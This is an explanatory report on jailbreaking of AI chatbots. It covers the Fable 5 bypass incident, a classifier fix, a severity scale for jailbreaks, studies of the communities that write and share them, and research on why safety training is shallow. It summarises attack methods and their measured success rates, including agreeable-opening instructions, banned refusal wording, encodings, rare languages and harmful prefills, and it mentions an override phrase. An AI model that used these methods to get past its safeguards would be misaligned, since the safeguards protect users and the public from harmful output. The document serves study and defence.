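There is some tension in this, because if other models are just as useful, defenders lose little by switching to them. The signatories can answer that the matching results concern only the technique in Amazon's report, and that Fable 5 is better at other defensive work. But that would mean the model has unusual abilities, which is what worried the government. Their strongest point is about this particular bypass. Moussouris put it most firmly, saying that nobody could meaningfully fix it without making the model worse at defence.

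Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that the order was on "very shaky legal ground", because Lutnick relied on powers that lawmakers had not designed for publicly accessible AI systems. After the controls ended, Christopher Padilla, who ran export administration at the Commerce Department under George W. Bush, criticised the episode in CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic’s Mythos, Fable* as ad hoc policymaking.

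### The new classifier and the safety margin

The fix was an extra safety classifier that recognises the behaviour described in Amazon's report. Anthropic says it blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, and that in the rest the model may give information too vague to help an attacker. The figure doesn't cover other jailbreaks. Testers from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which is part of Lutnick's Commerce Department, examined both the old safeguards, whose failure had prompted his order, and the new ones. Anthropic says the testers agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

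The new classifier also flags harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging. Anthropic has not given a number, so outsiders cannot judge how much legitimate work it disrupts. Blocked requests go to Opus 4.8, which found the same vulnerabilities in Anthropic's comparison, so a blocked user may still get much the same answer.

This cost follows from the way Anthropic sets its classifiers. In a more detailed account published in July, Anthropic sorts security requests into four categories:

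| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Writing exploits, finding flaws that other widely available models miss | Block until Anthropic can better identify legitimate users |
| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other tools already find | Allow many, but block a large fraction |
| Benign | Debugging, repairing simple or known flaws | Allow, apart from mistakes |

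"Dual-use" activity is useful to both attackers and defenders. The safety margin, meaning the probably harmless requests that the classifiers block anyway, overlaps heavily with the low-risk category. Anthropic classed the Amazon technique as a minor jailbreak that reached only this margin. Most of the results fit that classification, but the single exploit demonstration looks more like it belongs in the high-risk category.

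When attackers are rare, a wide margin can block many honest requests for each attack it stops. Suppose 100 of a million requests come from attackers, and widening the margin stops ten more of them but also blocks another 1% of the honest requests. Anthropic would then turn away about 10,000 more honest requests, or 1,000 for every extra attack it stopped. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much damage each attack would do.

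The classifiers' categories are also specialised. They treat security tests of an exchange's matching engine, the program that pairs buy and sell orders, as high-risk, but they exclude fraud and general financial crime. Anthropic says only that separate classifiers cover some of the excluded subjects.

### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

After the suspension, Anthropic acknowledged that developers had no common standard for deciding which jailbreaks to treat as urgent, and that governments had none for deciding when to act. In July it published a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, developed with its Glasswing partners, including Amazon, whose report had started the affair.

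The scale runs from CJS-0 (informational) through CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium) and CJS-3 (high) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. An assessor scores a jailbreak on four criteria:

- **Capability gain** is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools already available. The top score, 4, is for output at the level of an expert, or output that greatly speeds up experts, with severe consequences if someone misuses it. The score falls if the attacker needs expertise to pick out the few answers that work.
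- **Breadth** is the number of different targets or tasks on which the technique works. A technique that works on only a single vulnerability scores 0.
- **Ease of weaponization** is how little effort and skill an attacker needs to get from the technique to a working attack.
- **Discoverability** is how easily an attacker could obtain the technique. A public one gets the full score, while one that takes months of specialist work, or that a trusted reporter keeps confidential, gets 0.

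The assessor adds the four scores and converts the total into a level. The assessor may raise that level, for example because a fix is unlikely soon or because the jailbreak is more dangerous when combined with another, but may not lower it. If capability gain is 0, the assessor stops scoring and rates the jailbreak CJS-0.

Anthropic measures capability gain against existing tools because the scale is meant to reflect the risk a jailbreak adds. If a free scanner already finds a flaw, an attacker gains nothing by tricking a chatbot into finding it.

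The draft illustrates this with Log4Shell, a flaw in Log4j, a logging component used in a great many Java programs. The flaw became public in December 2021 and let attackers run their own code on other people's servers. Anthropic imagines that somebody had jailbroken a model into finding it that month, when no other tool could. The jailbreak would have scored high for capability gain because it gave the attacker a way into a vast number of systems. If the technique worked only on that flaw, it would score 0 for breadth, but an assessor could still raise the final level, as the draft allows for new critical flaws in widely used software. Every scanner now detects Log4Shell, so a jailbreak that produced the same answer today would score 0 for capability gain and be rated CJS-0. As SecurityBrief New Zealand points out, the same behaviour can receive different ratings at different times.

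On Anthropic's comparison, the Amazon technique would also score 0 or close to it for capability gain. It would do much worse on the last two criteria, since it needed only a plain request that any programmer might make, but those scores would not count if the capability gain were exactly 0. The scale therefore incorporates Anthropic's side of the argument with Sacks, and the company drafted it within weeks of losing access to its own product. Others therefore have reason to examine the rule, but it is sensible, because withdrawing one model protects nobody if attackers can get the same help from eight others.

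The moving baseline can hide a general rise in danger. If several companies release models with the same dangerous ability, a jailbreak of any one of them adds little to what the others offer. Each jailbreak might then receive a low rating even though attackers are much better equipped than they were a year earlier. The scale rates individual jailbreaks, so it cannot replace a judgement about how dangerous models in general have become.

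Security practitioners already had a model for such a scale in the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates ordinary software flaws from 0 to 10. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* argues that because jailbreaks will never be fully solved, organisations need a standard measure of severity to decide which to deal with first. In November the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, proposed such a rating system. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that it grades jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment. These closely match three of Anthropic's four criteria, so the July draft has probably influenced the wider industry, but the forum's system was still a proposal on 10 November.

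### Where to report a jailbreak

A common scale is useful only if reports reach someone who can act on them. Amazon had direct access to Anthropic, and Amazon's chief executive could raise the matter with the Treasury secretary. Most people who find jailbreaks don't have such contacts. When Barton-Cooper reported his to xAI, he received only an automated reply.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave argue that most developers lack a good channel for outside reports. Researchers also face a legal risk, because looking for harmful answers breaks the companies' terms of use, and the usual promises not to pursue people who report security flaws may not cover jailbreaks. Companies that grade reports themselves have an interest in rating them low. Fear of lawsuits may discourage other companies from replying, since a written record of a known danger could help someone prove negligence. Barton-Cooper and Gleave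 offer no direct evidence that this fear kept any particular company silent.

Google instead relies on reporting buttons inside its products. It says that such problems need long-term work across several disciplines, which a disclosure programme would not provide. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried the buttons and found that they could complain about a single answer but not describe a technique. They also dispute that repairs must take long, because some methods let a developer block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. The new Fable 5 classifier partly supports their view, since Anthropic trained it in under three weeks, though it also interferes with some harmless requests.

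Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the openness of Anthropic's new programme for cyberattack jailbreaks to outside pressure after the suspension. Anthropic still demands confidentiality for jailbreaks involving chemical and biological weapons, though the danger from these is hardly smaller. A company could reply that details of a weapons jailbreak are harder to publish safely. Barton-Cooper and Gleave accept that early publication is risky, and propose agreements that keep prompts and harmful answers secret but let researchers describe their work in general terms once the flaw is fixed or a set period has passed. Researchers would also be free to warn governments and other affected developers.

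In the long run, they want an independent clearing house to receive reports, grade them by a common standard and tell every affected company at once. The CERT Coordination Center already does similar work for ordinary software. In July 2026, researchers from several American universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports of AI flaws into the center's existing process. Developers can still choose whether to respond.

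## Who writes jailbreaks and how they spread

Many people who find a jailbreak share it with other users and never report it to the developer. In ChatGPT's first year, they did much of this sharing publicly on Reddit, the chat service Discord and websites that collect prompts, so researchers could copy the prompts, count the accounts that posted them and test whether they worked.

### A year of public prompts

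In *Do Anything Now*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) collected 15,140 prompts from three Reddit forums, six Discord servers, three websites and two existing collections, covering December 2022 to December 2023. They classed 1,405 of the prompts, about 9%, as jailbreaks. They relied mainly on users' own labels, such as a "Jailbreak" tag on a post, and reviewed the Reddit and Discord prompts by hand. To check the classification, three people independently sorted 200 supposed jailbreaks and 200 ordinary prompts, and they agreed almost perfectly. People can evidently recognise a jailbreak prompt by reading it, although they cannot tell from this whether it works.

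The jailbreaks came from at least 803 accounts, 632 of which posted only one. Most contributors were probably amateurs who had one idea and then stopped. But 28 accounts kept refining prompts for more than 100 days and shared nine each on average, possibly as much as 18% of the collection. The most active, a Discord account, shared 36 prompts over 250 days and quickly adapted them to newer models such as GPT-4 and Google's Bard.

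To see how prompts descended from one another, Shen and colleagues counted the character changes needed to turn each prompt into each of the others. They linked the pairs that were similar enough, and an algorithm sorted the linked prompts into 131 families of similar prompts, which the paper calls "communities". About 91% of the families had fewer than nine prompts, and these involved two accounts and lasted 42 days on average. The 11 larger families involved 24 accounts and lasted 208 days on average. The original DAN role-play and its close variants formed one of the larger families.

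New prompts usually appeared on Reddit or Discord first and reached the websites an average of 23 days later. Until August 2023, Reddit and Discord supplied most jailbreak prompts each month. From September, the websites supplied more than 75%. One of these websites, FlowGPT, accounted for 405 prompts over the whole period. Some FlowGPT users packaged a jailbreak with a model, so visitors no longer had to copy a prompt from a forum and paste it into ChatGPT.

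Another website, JailbreakChat, let visitors vote on prompts. *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025) uses the votes to estimate when each prompt went viral. It then simulates novices who choose prompts with many votes and experienced users who follow the latest prompts. This is a plausible picture of how a few authors can supply many users, but the simulation assumes these two kinds of user.

### How well the public prompts worked

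Shen and colleagues also tested five prompts from each of the 11 large families. They had GPT-4 write 30 questions for each of 13 subjects that OpenAI's policies restricted, checked the questions by hand, and asked every question five times with every prompt:

13 × 30 × 5 × 11 × 5 = 107,250 attempts

An attempt counted as a success if the model answered the question. Five prompts succeeded more than 95% of the time on both GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT at its launch, and GPT-4. The oldest had been online for more than 240 days.

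GPT-3.5 answered 41% of the questions without any jailbreak, including 97% of those about political lobbying and 80% of those asking for financial advice. Jailbreak prompts reduced the rate for financial advice to 75%, apparently because some role-plays led the model away from the question. The prompts had a much larger effect on questions about illegal activity, raising the rate from 5% to 52% on average and to 100% with the best prompt.

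The researchers repeated the test on two later versions of GPT-3.5:

| Version of GPT-3.5 | No jailbreak | Average of the 55 prompts | Best prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | 41.0% | 68.5% | 99.8% |
| June 2023 | 41.3% | 67.1% | 99.7% |
| November 2023 | 41.6% | 10.3% | 47.7% |

By November, a user who pasted in a typical jailbreak was less likely to get an answer than one who asked without it. The model even refused to add 1 and 1 when the sum came with a known jailbreak. OpenAI had probably added a safeguard that recognised known jailbreak prompts, though it had not announced one. Small changes in wording can get past such a safeguard. When the researchers altered a tenth of the words in the best prompt, its success rate rose from 48% to 86%.

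These figures are out of date, since developers have replaced both models several times. *PrompTrend* (2025), which monitored several platforms and tested the prompts it found, reports success rates of 2.8% for prompts from Discord, 2.1% for Reddit and 1.3% for the code-sharing site GitHub. The tests differ too much for the fall from 68.5% to measure progress in safety training. Discord was still an important source, with 42.9% of the jailbreaks appearing there first.

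### From forum posts to chat logs

When Shen and colleagues studied the Reddit forum r/ChatGPTJailbreak, it had about 13,500 members, but they found jailbreak prompts from only 183 accounts. Most members seem to have come to read, copy or comment. The forum had more than 229,000 members when Reddit banned it on 18 December 2025 (PiunikaWeb, 2025). The Star (2025), citing a WIRED investigation, reported that users had been sharing ways to make Google's Gemini alter women's clothing in photographs, for instance by putting them in bikinis. Reddit said its rules prohibited intimate images made without consent.

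Logs of real conversations include people who never share their prompts publicly. In *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking*, Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian (2025) combined 2.2 million conversations from public datasets. They counted a conversation as a jailbreak attempt if automatic scoring rated the user's side toxic, and as a success if it rated the chatbot's side toxic as well. By this measure, 110,229 conversations, about 5%, were attempts, and a third of those succeeded.

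The 5% figure is a poor estimate of the share of chatbot use that is jailbreaking. It could include insults typed at a chatbot and might miss polite requests for a poison recipe. Some of the logs also came from the hacking conference DEF CON and from a website that encouraged people to share their wildest conversations.

Creo and colleagues found that jailbreak attempts were hardly more complex than ordinary conversations in vocabulary, predictability or readability. They conclude that users have reached a natural ceiling on complexity, and they doubt the common view that jailbreaking is an escalating arms race. In the dataset covering the longest period, users' messages stayed about equally toxic, while the chatbot's replies became less toxic in June 2023, probably because OpenAI had updated its models. But the method may have excluded prompts complex enough to exceed that ceiling, because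 a toxicity score can miss an elaborate attack written in clean language. The published jailbreaks that Shen and colleagues collected were one and a half times as long as ordinary prompts, and they grew longer over the year.

### What the authors say they want

For *Summon a Demon and Bind It*, Inie, Stray and Derczynski (2023) interviewed 28 people who attacked language models. They held the interviews by video in December 2022 and January 2023, when DAN was new. They first approached the most active people in online discussions, then asked each interviewee to suggest others. Participants included researchers at Microsoft and Google, an artist, students and someone who managed inventory at a cannabis farm. Many demonstrated an attack on screen. The interviewers tagged more than 2,000 passages in the transcripts and grouped the tags into themes. The last interviews added little to those themes.

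The interviewees had no settled name for what they were doing. Inie and colleagues called it "red teaming", although that term usually implies the system owner's permission and most of the interviewees worked in their own time. The researchers sorted the motives into intrinsic ones (curiosity, fun and concern about harm) and extrinsic ones (work and social recognition).

*Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents* (Grosse and Ebert, 2025) surveyed 906 British adults who used a chatbot at least weekly in the summer of 2024. Of these, 231 had tried to get an answer that the chatbot had at first refused, which is about 28% of those who answered the question and about two thirds of those who had ever met a refusal. The 231 could include people who only rephrased a misunderstood question, and the survey did not ask whether the attempts worked.

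**Curiosity and play** are the best-documented motives. One interviewee described getting "trapped for an hour or two" in experiments he had not planned, and another asked why the activity needed a purpose. In the survey, which let respondents choose more than one reason, 129 people said they were exploring the chatbot's limits and 121 said they wanted entertainment.

**Status** is harder to measure because few people volunteer it as their reason. Many interviewees mentioned it when asked about outside rewards, and one recalled a ChatGPT joke that about 100,000 people had seen. Recognition also depends on an audience. Pliny started a Discord community for jailbreakers in May 2023, according to VentureBeat.

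Walker wrote DAN partly to protest over-blocking. The survey did not list this motive as an answer, but two respondents described something like it in their own words. One was writing a book with a gory scene, and the other felt that the chatbot had misread a harmless request. A further 120 respondents wanted specific information, though the survey does not show how many had a good reason to want it. One of Pliny's jailbreaks got ChatGPT to write explicit lyrics and interpret X-ray images, and many people would consider both acceptable.

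**Research and concern about safety** overlap with play as motives. One interviewee wanted the public to see that chatbots "will break down immediately" against a clever opponent. Members of a professional team said they had built their tools from what hobbyists posted on Twitter, so public jailbreaks also help defenders. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) reports interviews with people who study such attacks. Their reasons included curiosity about what users were already doing, gaps in the technical literature and the wish to make models safer. Researchers have an interest in describing their work this way, but some do publish fixes as well as attacks.

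Some people also attack models to expose bots on social media. *Ignore All Previous Instructions* (2026) describes users who give a suspected bot new instructions to try to make it reveal itself, and treats this as peaceful resistance to automated propaganda. Its best-known example, an account with a Russian flag that appeared to reveal itself as a bot, comes from an unverified screenshot. The method is closer to prompt injection than to jailbreaking, because the bot's operator never meant strangers to give it instructions.

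Crime hardly appears in the interviews or the survey, and neither could have measured it well. Inie and colleagues admit that participants were unlikely to confess to anything illegal. The services people sell are better evidence. Todd's *Uncensored AI Service Tied to Grok, Despite Its No-Jailbreak Claims* describes Kriminal.ai, a subscription chatbot for cybercriminals with a public price list. Investigators at ThreatDown found that it was reselling jailbroken access to xAI's Grok. Like the attack tool that Trim built on Claude, such a service lets many customers who could not write a jailbreak use one that someone else wrote.

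Criminals may not need a jailbreak. Markovic (2026) reports in *Uncensored AI sold on hacking forum as alternative to ChatGPT and Claude* that the security company Sophos found a service called Luciferus on a hacking forum in September 2026. Its sellers offered an uncensored model that could write malware, as an alternative to jailbreaking a mainstream chatbot. People who make sexual images of others without consent have a similar choice. *It Takes a Forum* (2026) found that users of one 4chan thread discussed both jailbroken general-purpose models and modified models that anyone can download, while Reddit users more often promoted commercial tools.

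### Phone phreaks and unlocked iPhones

Chatbot jailbreakers swap discoveries much as phone phreaks did. Phreaks were hobbyists who explored the American telephone network from the late 1950s, some to get free calls and others mainly to understand the system. The network's long-distance equipment took instructions from tones on the same line that carried callers' voices, so anyone who could imitate the tones could control a call. A chatbot also receives its rules and its user's words through one channel. Telephone companies eventually moved their control signals to a separate channel, which stopped the tones from working, but today's language models have no equivalent separation.

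The iPhone went on sale in June 2007, and by late August 17-year-old George Hotz had unlocked one to work on networks other than AT&T's. Other owners broke Apple's restrictions to change the background picture or, as Inie and colleagues note, to install pirated software. Hotz had to open the phone and solder it. A chatbot jailbreak requires no such knowledge of the system, only creative writing, as Shen and colleagues point out in an early version of their paper. In *Don't Listen To Me* (2024), a user study with 92 participants, people without special expertise also jailbroke models, although those who rated their own knowledge higher tended to do better.

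iPhones and chatbots also differ in who controls the product once someone has got around its restrictions. The owner of an unlocked iPhone could put off Apple's next update. Most chatbots run on the developer's computers, so the developer can watch for a jailbreak and block it for everyone at once, as OpenAI probably did in November 2023. A model that people download and run themselves is more like the phone.

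### Private prompts, volunteers and harm

Researchers' collections of jailbreak prompts are incomplete. On Discord, some prompt writers asked others not to repost their prompts where developers might notice them. One family of prompts took 109 days to spread from Discord to the websites and 142 days to reach Reddit, and prompts that never left a private server are missing from the collections. Researchers also missed some public posts. The earliest DAN prompt that Shen and colleagues found on Reddit dates from 8 January 2023, although DAN had been circulating there since December 2022. Reddit's ban on r/ChatGPTJailbreak has probably made such research harder, because the subreddit's members can move to places that outsiders cannot search.

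The people who agree to interviews are not typical either. Inie and colleagues looked for people who already published openly, which favours those with nothing to hide and some interest in being heard. They approached twelve people who were not men, and only four agreed to take part. The British survey reached a much wider group, but it relied on self-reports.

The number of prompts is also a poor measure of harm. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (2026) collected 97,895 threads from cybercrime forums by searching for terms such as "GPT", "Copilot" and "machine learning". That is evidence of great interest in AI, but a thread can match even if nobody in it has jailbroken a model or attacked a victim. The 1,405 public jailbreaks include many near-copies, and nobody knows how often people used each one or what they asked for. A single private prompt behind a paid criminal service could do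 more damage than hundreds of public ones that people use for jokes.

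## Why restrictions are bypassed so soon after release

Walker wrote DAN in about an hour and a half, using only the chat window that every ChatGPT user had. There were probably two reasons this was possible. ChatGPT's restrictions had gaps that an amateur could easily reach, and so many amateurs were trying that, by simple probability, one of them was bound to find a gap quickly. Research on safety training explains where the gaps come from.

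### Competing aims and uneven coverage

The best-known explanation comes from *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023), which argues that a chatbot's training has competing aims. The chatbot should continue text plausibly, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, and one answer usually satisfies all three. A jailbreak writer looks for wording that makes these aims conflict, so that refusing would mean disobeying a harmless-looking instruction or continuing the text implausibly. DAN did this with a dense set of rules for playing a character.

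Wei and colleagues tested this idea on GPT-4 with 32 harmful requests, adapted from those OpenAI and Anthropic had used to test their own models. GPT-4 answered 3% of them when asked plainly. It answered 22% when an added instruction made it open with an agreeable phrase, but only 6% when the phrase was a neutral greeting. Rules against the usual wording of a refusal raised the rate to 25%, and reversing those rules brought it to zero. The attacks and their controls were otherwise alike, so the conflict between aims probably made the difference. However, the sample was small, so 22% represents seven answers and 6% represents two.

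Safety training also has gaps. A model learns languages, codes and file formats from an enormous body of text, but it learns to refuse from a much smaller set of examples, mostly in ordinary prose. It may therefore understand requests in forms it never learned to refuse. When Wei and colleagues put their requests into a common computer encoding, GPT-4 answered 34% of them. The older GPT-3.5 Turbo answered 3%, mainly because it could not read the encoding. Because the weaker model was safer here, Wei and colleagues doubt that larger models will solve the problem, as each new ability needs its own safety training.

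Combinations of techniques are even harder to guard against. Against Anthropic's Claude v1.3, telling the model to begin with an agreeable opening worked on none of the 32 requests, forbidding refusal wording worked on 16%, and encoding the request worked on 38%. Using all three together worked on 66%. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) explores the same idea, that a model can resist several techniques separately but fail when an attacker combines them.

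Wei and colleagues could not inspect the companies' training data, so their evidence is indirect, and *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still called their account a prominent hypothesis. Some later evidence for uneven coverage is also weaker than it looks. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026), Nguyen, Menon and colleagues translated harmful requests into languages that are rare in training data, such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic, and gave them to three small models. A judge that only searched for refusal phrases counted 96.0% of the attacks as successes. A stricter judge, which checked whether the answer was specific and convincing, counted 2.7%. Of 50 answers from one model, 31 just translated the request back into English. Wei and colleagues labelled their answers by hand, with a separate category for unclear ones, so this error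 probably affects their results less.

### The first words of an answer

A chatbot writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token depends on the ones before it. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) found that safety training mostly changes the first few tokens of an answer. On 330 harmful requests, the safety-trained version of Meta's Llama 2 opened with one of two stock phrases 96.1% of the time. Even a model without safety training usually continues a refusal once it has started one. The version of Llama 2 without safety training gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests, but when Qi and colleagues forced it to begin with a refusal phrase, the figure fell to between 2.1% and 16.4%, depending on the phrase.

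They then compared the two versions token by token on harmful answers that another model had written. Their measure was the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which shows how far the trained model's probabilities *p* for the next token *w* depart from the untrained model's probabilities *q*:

*D* = Σ *p*(*w*) ln [*p*(*w*) / *q*(*w*)]

Suppose the untrained model opens with a refusal word 10% of the time and the trained one 95% of the time. With words grouped only as refusals or non-refusals, *D* is about 2.0. If the two models later assign probabilities of 55% and 60% to the next harmful word, *D* is about 0.005, and the training has almost no effect at that point. Qi and colleagues found large differences at the first few tokens and small ones afterwards in both Llama 2 and Google's Gemma. When they supplied the opening tokens of a harmful answer, the share of harmful continuations rose from near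 zero to over 50%. This helps explain why an agreeable opening was such an effective attack in the earlier tests.

Training produces this result partly because human trainers do not naturally write example answers that begin to help with a crime and then stop. A model that always opens with a refusal also gets no practice at recovering from a bad opening. Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, add a mathematical reason. Training changes a model most where its predictions are poor, and once a refusal has begun, even a model without this training predicts the rest of it well. If the model already gives each later token a probability above 1 − ε, the effect of training on its prediction there is smaller than *C*√(2ε), where *C* is a constant. With ε = 0.02 the limit is 0.2*C*. In their measurements the later tokens had probabilities nearer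 0.5, for which the limit is five times as high, so the proof idealises a real tendency.

Lyu and colleagues also correct the earlier finding. In their tests, a short harmful passage could turn the rest of an answer harmful even after a long refusal, so protecting a few more words would not be enough. Their attack requires control over the partly written answer. People who run a model on their own computers have that control, and some developer interfaces have offered it, but users of an ordinary chat window usually lack it.

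Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, have a related weakness. Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *First Token Matters*, tracked an internal signal associated with refusal and found that it dropped sharply at the first token the model wrote. Forcing that token to be a safety-related word cut harmful answers from 37% to 4% in one model and from 49% to 20% in another. They then trained a special token to do the same job. In the first model, it cut harmful answers to 2% for plain requests, but one strong type of jailbreak still succeeded 25% of the time, down from 62%. Yang and colleagues suspect that such jailbreaks act earlier, by changing whether the model classes the request as harmful, in which case weakness at the start of the model's output would explain only some jailbreaks.

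In October 2026, *ShallowDefend* still described the safety training of current models as shallow. Developers can make it deeper. Qi and colleagues improved resistance to several attacks by training on answers that start harmfully and then turn into refusals. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports a method whose effect between the 20th and 100th tokens was 2.7 times that of standard training. Models also seem to have the information they would need to refuse late in an answer, since *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) found that harmful and harmless answers become easier to tell apart inside the model as they get longer. But most of these experiments used small models that anyone can download, and outsiders cannot check how deep the safety training of ChatGPT or Claude goes.

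### Formal limits

Several groups have tried to prove that no amount of training or filtering could close every gap. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, assume that a language model is a mixture of a well-behaved part, *P*₊, and a badly behaved part, *P*₋, because it learned from both kinds of text:

*P* = α*P*₋ + (1 − α)*P*₊

Safety training makes α, the share of the bad part, small. They also assume that the two parts write differently, so that each sentence in the style of *P*₋ counts as evidence for it, with an average strength of at least β. A prompt in that style shifts the model towards its bad part, much as each new clue shifts a detective towards one suspect. As long as α is above zero, some prompt will make the model behave as badly as *P*₋, to within a margin ε. The number of sentences it needs is at most about

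(1/β) × (ln 1/α + ln 1/ε + ln 4)

If α is one in a billion, β is 10 and ε is 0.01, the formula gives 2.7, so three sentences are enough. If better training makes α a thousand times smaller, the formula gives 3.4, so four sentences are enough. These values of α and β are within the ranges that Wolf and colleagues estimated for Meta's models. On their assumptions, training that makes a behaviour rarer without removing it adds very little protection. A system prompt or a long conversation makes the attacker's task harder, because the model's own refusals count as evidence for its good part. Willison noticed this effect in ChatGPT's first week, when an early refusal spoiled the rest of his game.

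*LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) argues that no filter, even one outside the model, can judge every text by its meaning. The argument starts from Rice's theorem, a result in the theory of computing, which implies that no procedure can decide for every possible program whether it will behave in a given way when it runs. Chatbots write programs, so no filter could recognise all malicious ones by what they do. The paper concedes that the theorem does not strictly apply to real chatbots, whose answers and computers are finite.

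Glukhov and colleagues also make an argument that applies to finite texts. It assumes that the model can apply any reversible code the user describes, that the user can decode the answer, and that the filter does not have the code. Any harmless-looking answer, such as a bread recipe, could then be an encoded weapon recipe, so a filter based on meaning has to block everything or nothing. In practice, models make mistakes with complicated codes, and a filter that checks the request alongside the answer may detect the encoding instructions. Even a perfect filter would miss a user who splits a harmful task into harmless parts and requests each in a separate conversation. Glukhov and colleagues therefore recommend ordinary security measures such as access controls and user monitoring.

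Filters also have to use little computation, and Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) prove in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* that this limits what filters can catch. An attacker can hide a request in a puzzle that takes a set amount of computation to solve. The model has time to solve it, but a much faster filter does not, and cannot tell the prompt from an innocent one. The proof relies on standard cryptographic assumptions and on a specially constructed model whose behaviour, the researchers admit, may be contrived. The encrypted prompts that Townsend reported exploited a similar gap between model and filter.

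*Why Do Aligned LLMs Remain Jailbreakable* (Chen, Liu and Cao, 2026) studies small changes to a request that keep its harmful meaning but push the model from refusing towards answering. Under its assumptions, the network components that would have to cancel the effect of all such changes also produce useful answers, which creates a trade-off between safety and usefulness.

None of these results explains why jailbreaks appear within days. A proof that a bypass exists doesn't show how hard it is to find. A key exists for every encrypted file, but people still trust encryption because guessing a 128-bit key could take more than 10³⁸ attempts. Wolf and colleagues partly answer this, because their proof includes a method for constructing the prompt. They tried it on a version of Llama 2, and about three sentences were enough. However, they only made the model disagreeable, which is much easier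 than getting it to explain correctly how to build a weapon, and they used a second, specially trained model to write the prompts. The proofs are a good reason to doubt that developers will ever eliminate jailbreaks. How soon people find one depends on how many try and how often they succeed.

### The arithmetic of many attempts

If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, then all *n* attempts fail with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance of at least one success is therefore

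1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

Suppose *p*, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, is one in a million, and a million users make ten attempts each. The chance that at least one of them succeeds is about 99.995%. If the developer makes success a hundred times rarer, that chance falls to about 10%. The table compares those ten million attempts with 10,000 tests before release.

| Chance of success per attempt | At least one success in 10,000 tests | At least one success in 10 million attempts by users |
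|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 63% | Almost 100% |
| 1 in a million | 1% | 99.995% |
| 1 in 100 million | 0.01% | 10% |
| 1 in 10 billion | 0.0001% | 0.1% |

A developer who runs 10,000 tests will probably miss a one-in-a-million weakness that users are almost certain to find. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to estimate such weaknesses in advance. The method gives each prompt a probability *pᵢ* of producing a harmful answer, so the chance of at least one failure is 1 − ∏(1 − *pᵢ*). It then extrapolates from the riskiest prompts in a small test to a larger set. Of the misuse forecasts that used 900 prompts to predict the worst result among 90,000, 86% were accurate to within a factor of ten. The method assumes that attackers do not learn from their failures.

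Real attempts are neither independent nor equally likely to succeed, though the simple formula assumes both, and many are copies of one another. Suppose ten million attempts use only 1,000 different prompts, and each prompt works either for everybody or for nobody. The formula should then count 1,000 attempts, and with *p* at one in a million, the chance of any success is only 0.1%. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) describes this problem in an experiment that made a hundred nearly identical attempts per request.

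Chatbots usually choose their words with some randomness, so a prompt that fails once may work when repeated. Nguyen and colleagues sent the same 50 plain requests to a small Llama 2 model 100 times each. Their stricter judge found at least one harmful answer for half of the requests, but none when each request was sent only once. Some of the answers were incoherent, and judging a hundred answers per request instead of one creates more chances to mislabel a harmless answer as harmful.

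Requests also differ in difficulty. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, found that the formula holds well for each individual request, but that the average success rate across requests rises more slowly than it predicts. If half of all requests succeed 10% of the time and the other half 0.01% of the time, then after 100 attempts at each, nearly all of the easy requests have succeeded but only 1% of the hard ones, an average of about 50%. Applying the formula to the average success rate per attempt predicts 99%. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) disputes the exact curve that earlier researchers fitted to such averages, but it too assumes that prompts vary widely in difficulty. *A Red-Team Study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 Models* (2026) shows a similar pattern in an automated attack that keeps refining its prompt. Of the attack's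 477 successes against Fable 5, 247 came at the first step, and by the third step there were few new ones.

These differences matter most to someone who wants one particular forbidden answer. They do not delay the first public jailbreak, because it can be of any kind. For a given average success rate, unequal chances make at least one success more likely.

People also learn from failure, which the formula does not account for. The users who rewrote DAN after each round of refusals learned something from every refusal about what to change, so their attempts were not independent tries with the same chance of success.

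Once someone finds a prompt that works, others can copy it, so the odds of finding it no longer matter to them. Suppose only one attempt in a million finds such a prompt, but it works half the time for anyone who pastes it in. If 10,000 people each try it once, about 5,000 succeed. Copying also brings the prompt to the developer's attention, so a prompt kept private may last longer, but it reaches far fewer people.

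### The cost of false alarms

A developer could stop more attacks by refusing anything that looks suspicious, but most of the blocked requests would be legitimate, as with Fable 5's safety margin.

Suppose a chatbot receives ten million requests a day and one in 10,000 is harmful. That makes 1,000 harmful requests and 9,999,000 honest ones. If a safety classifier catches 95% of the harmful requests, it blocks 950 of them. The number of honest requests it blocks depends on its false-alarm rate:

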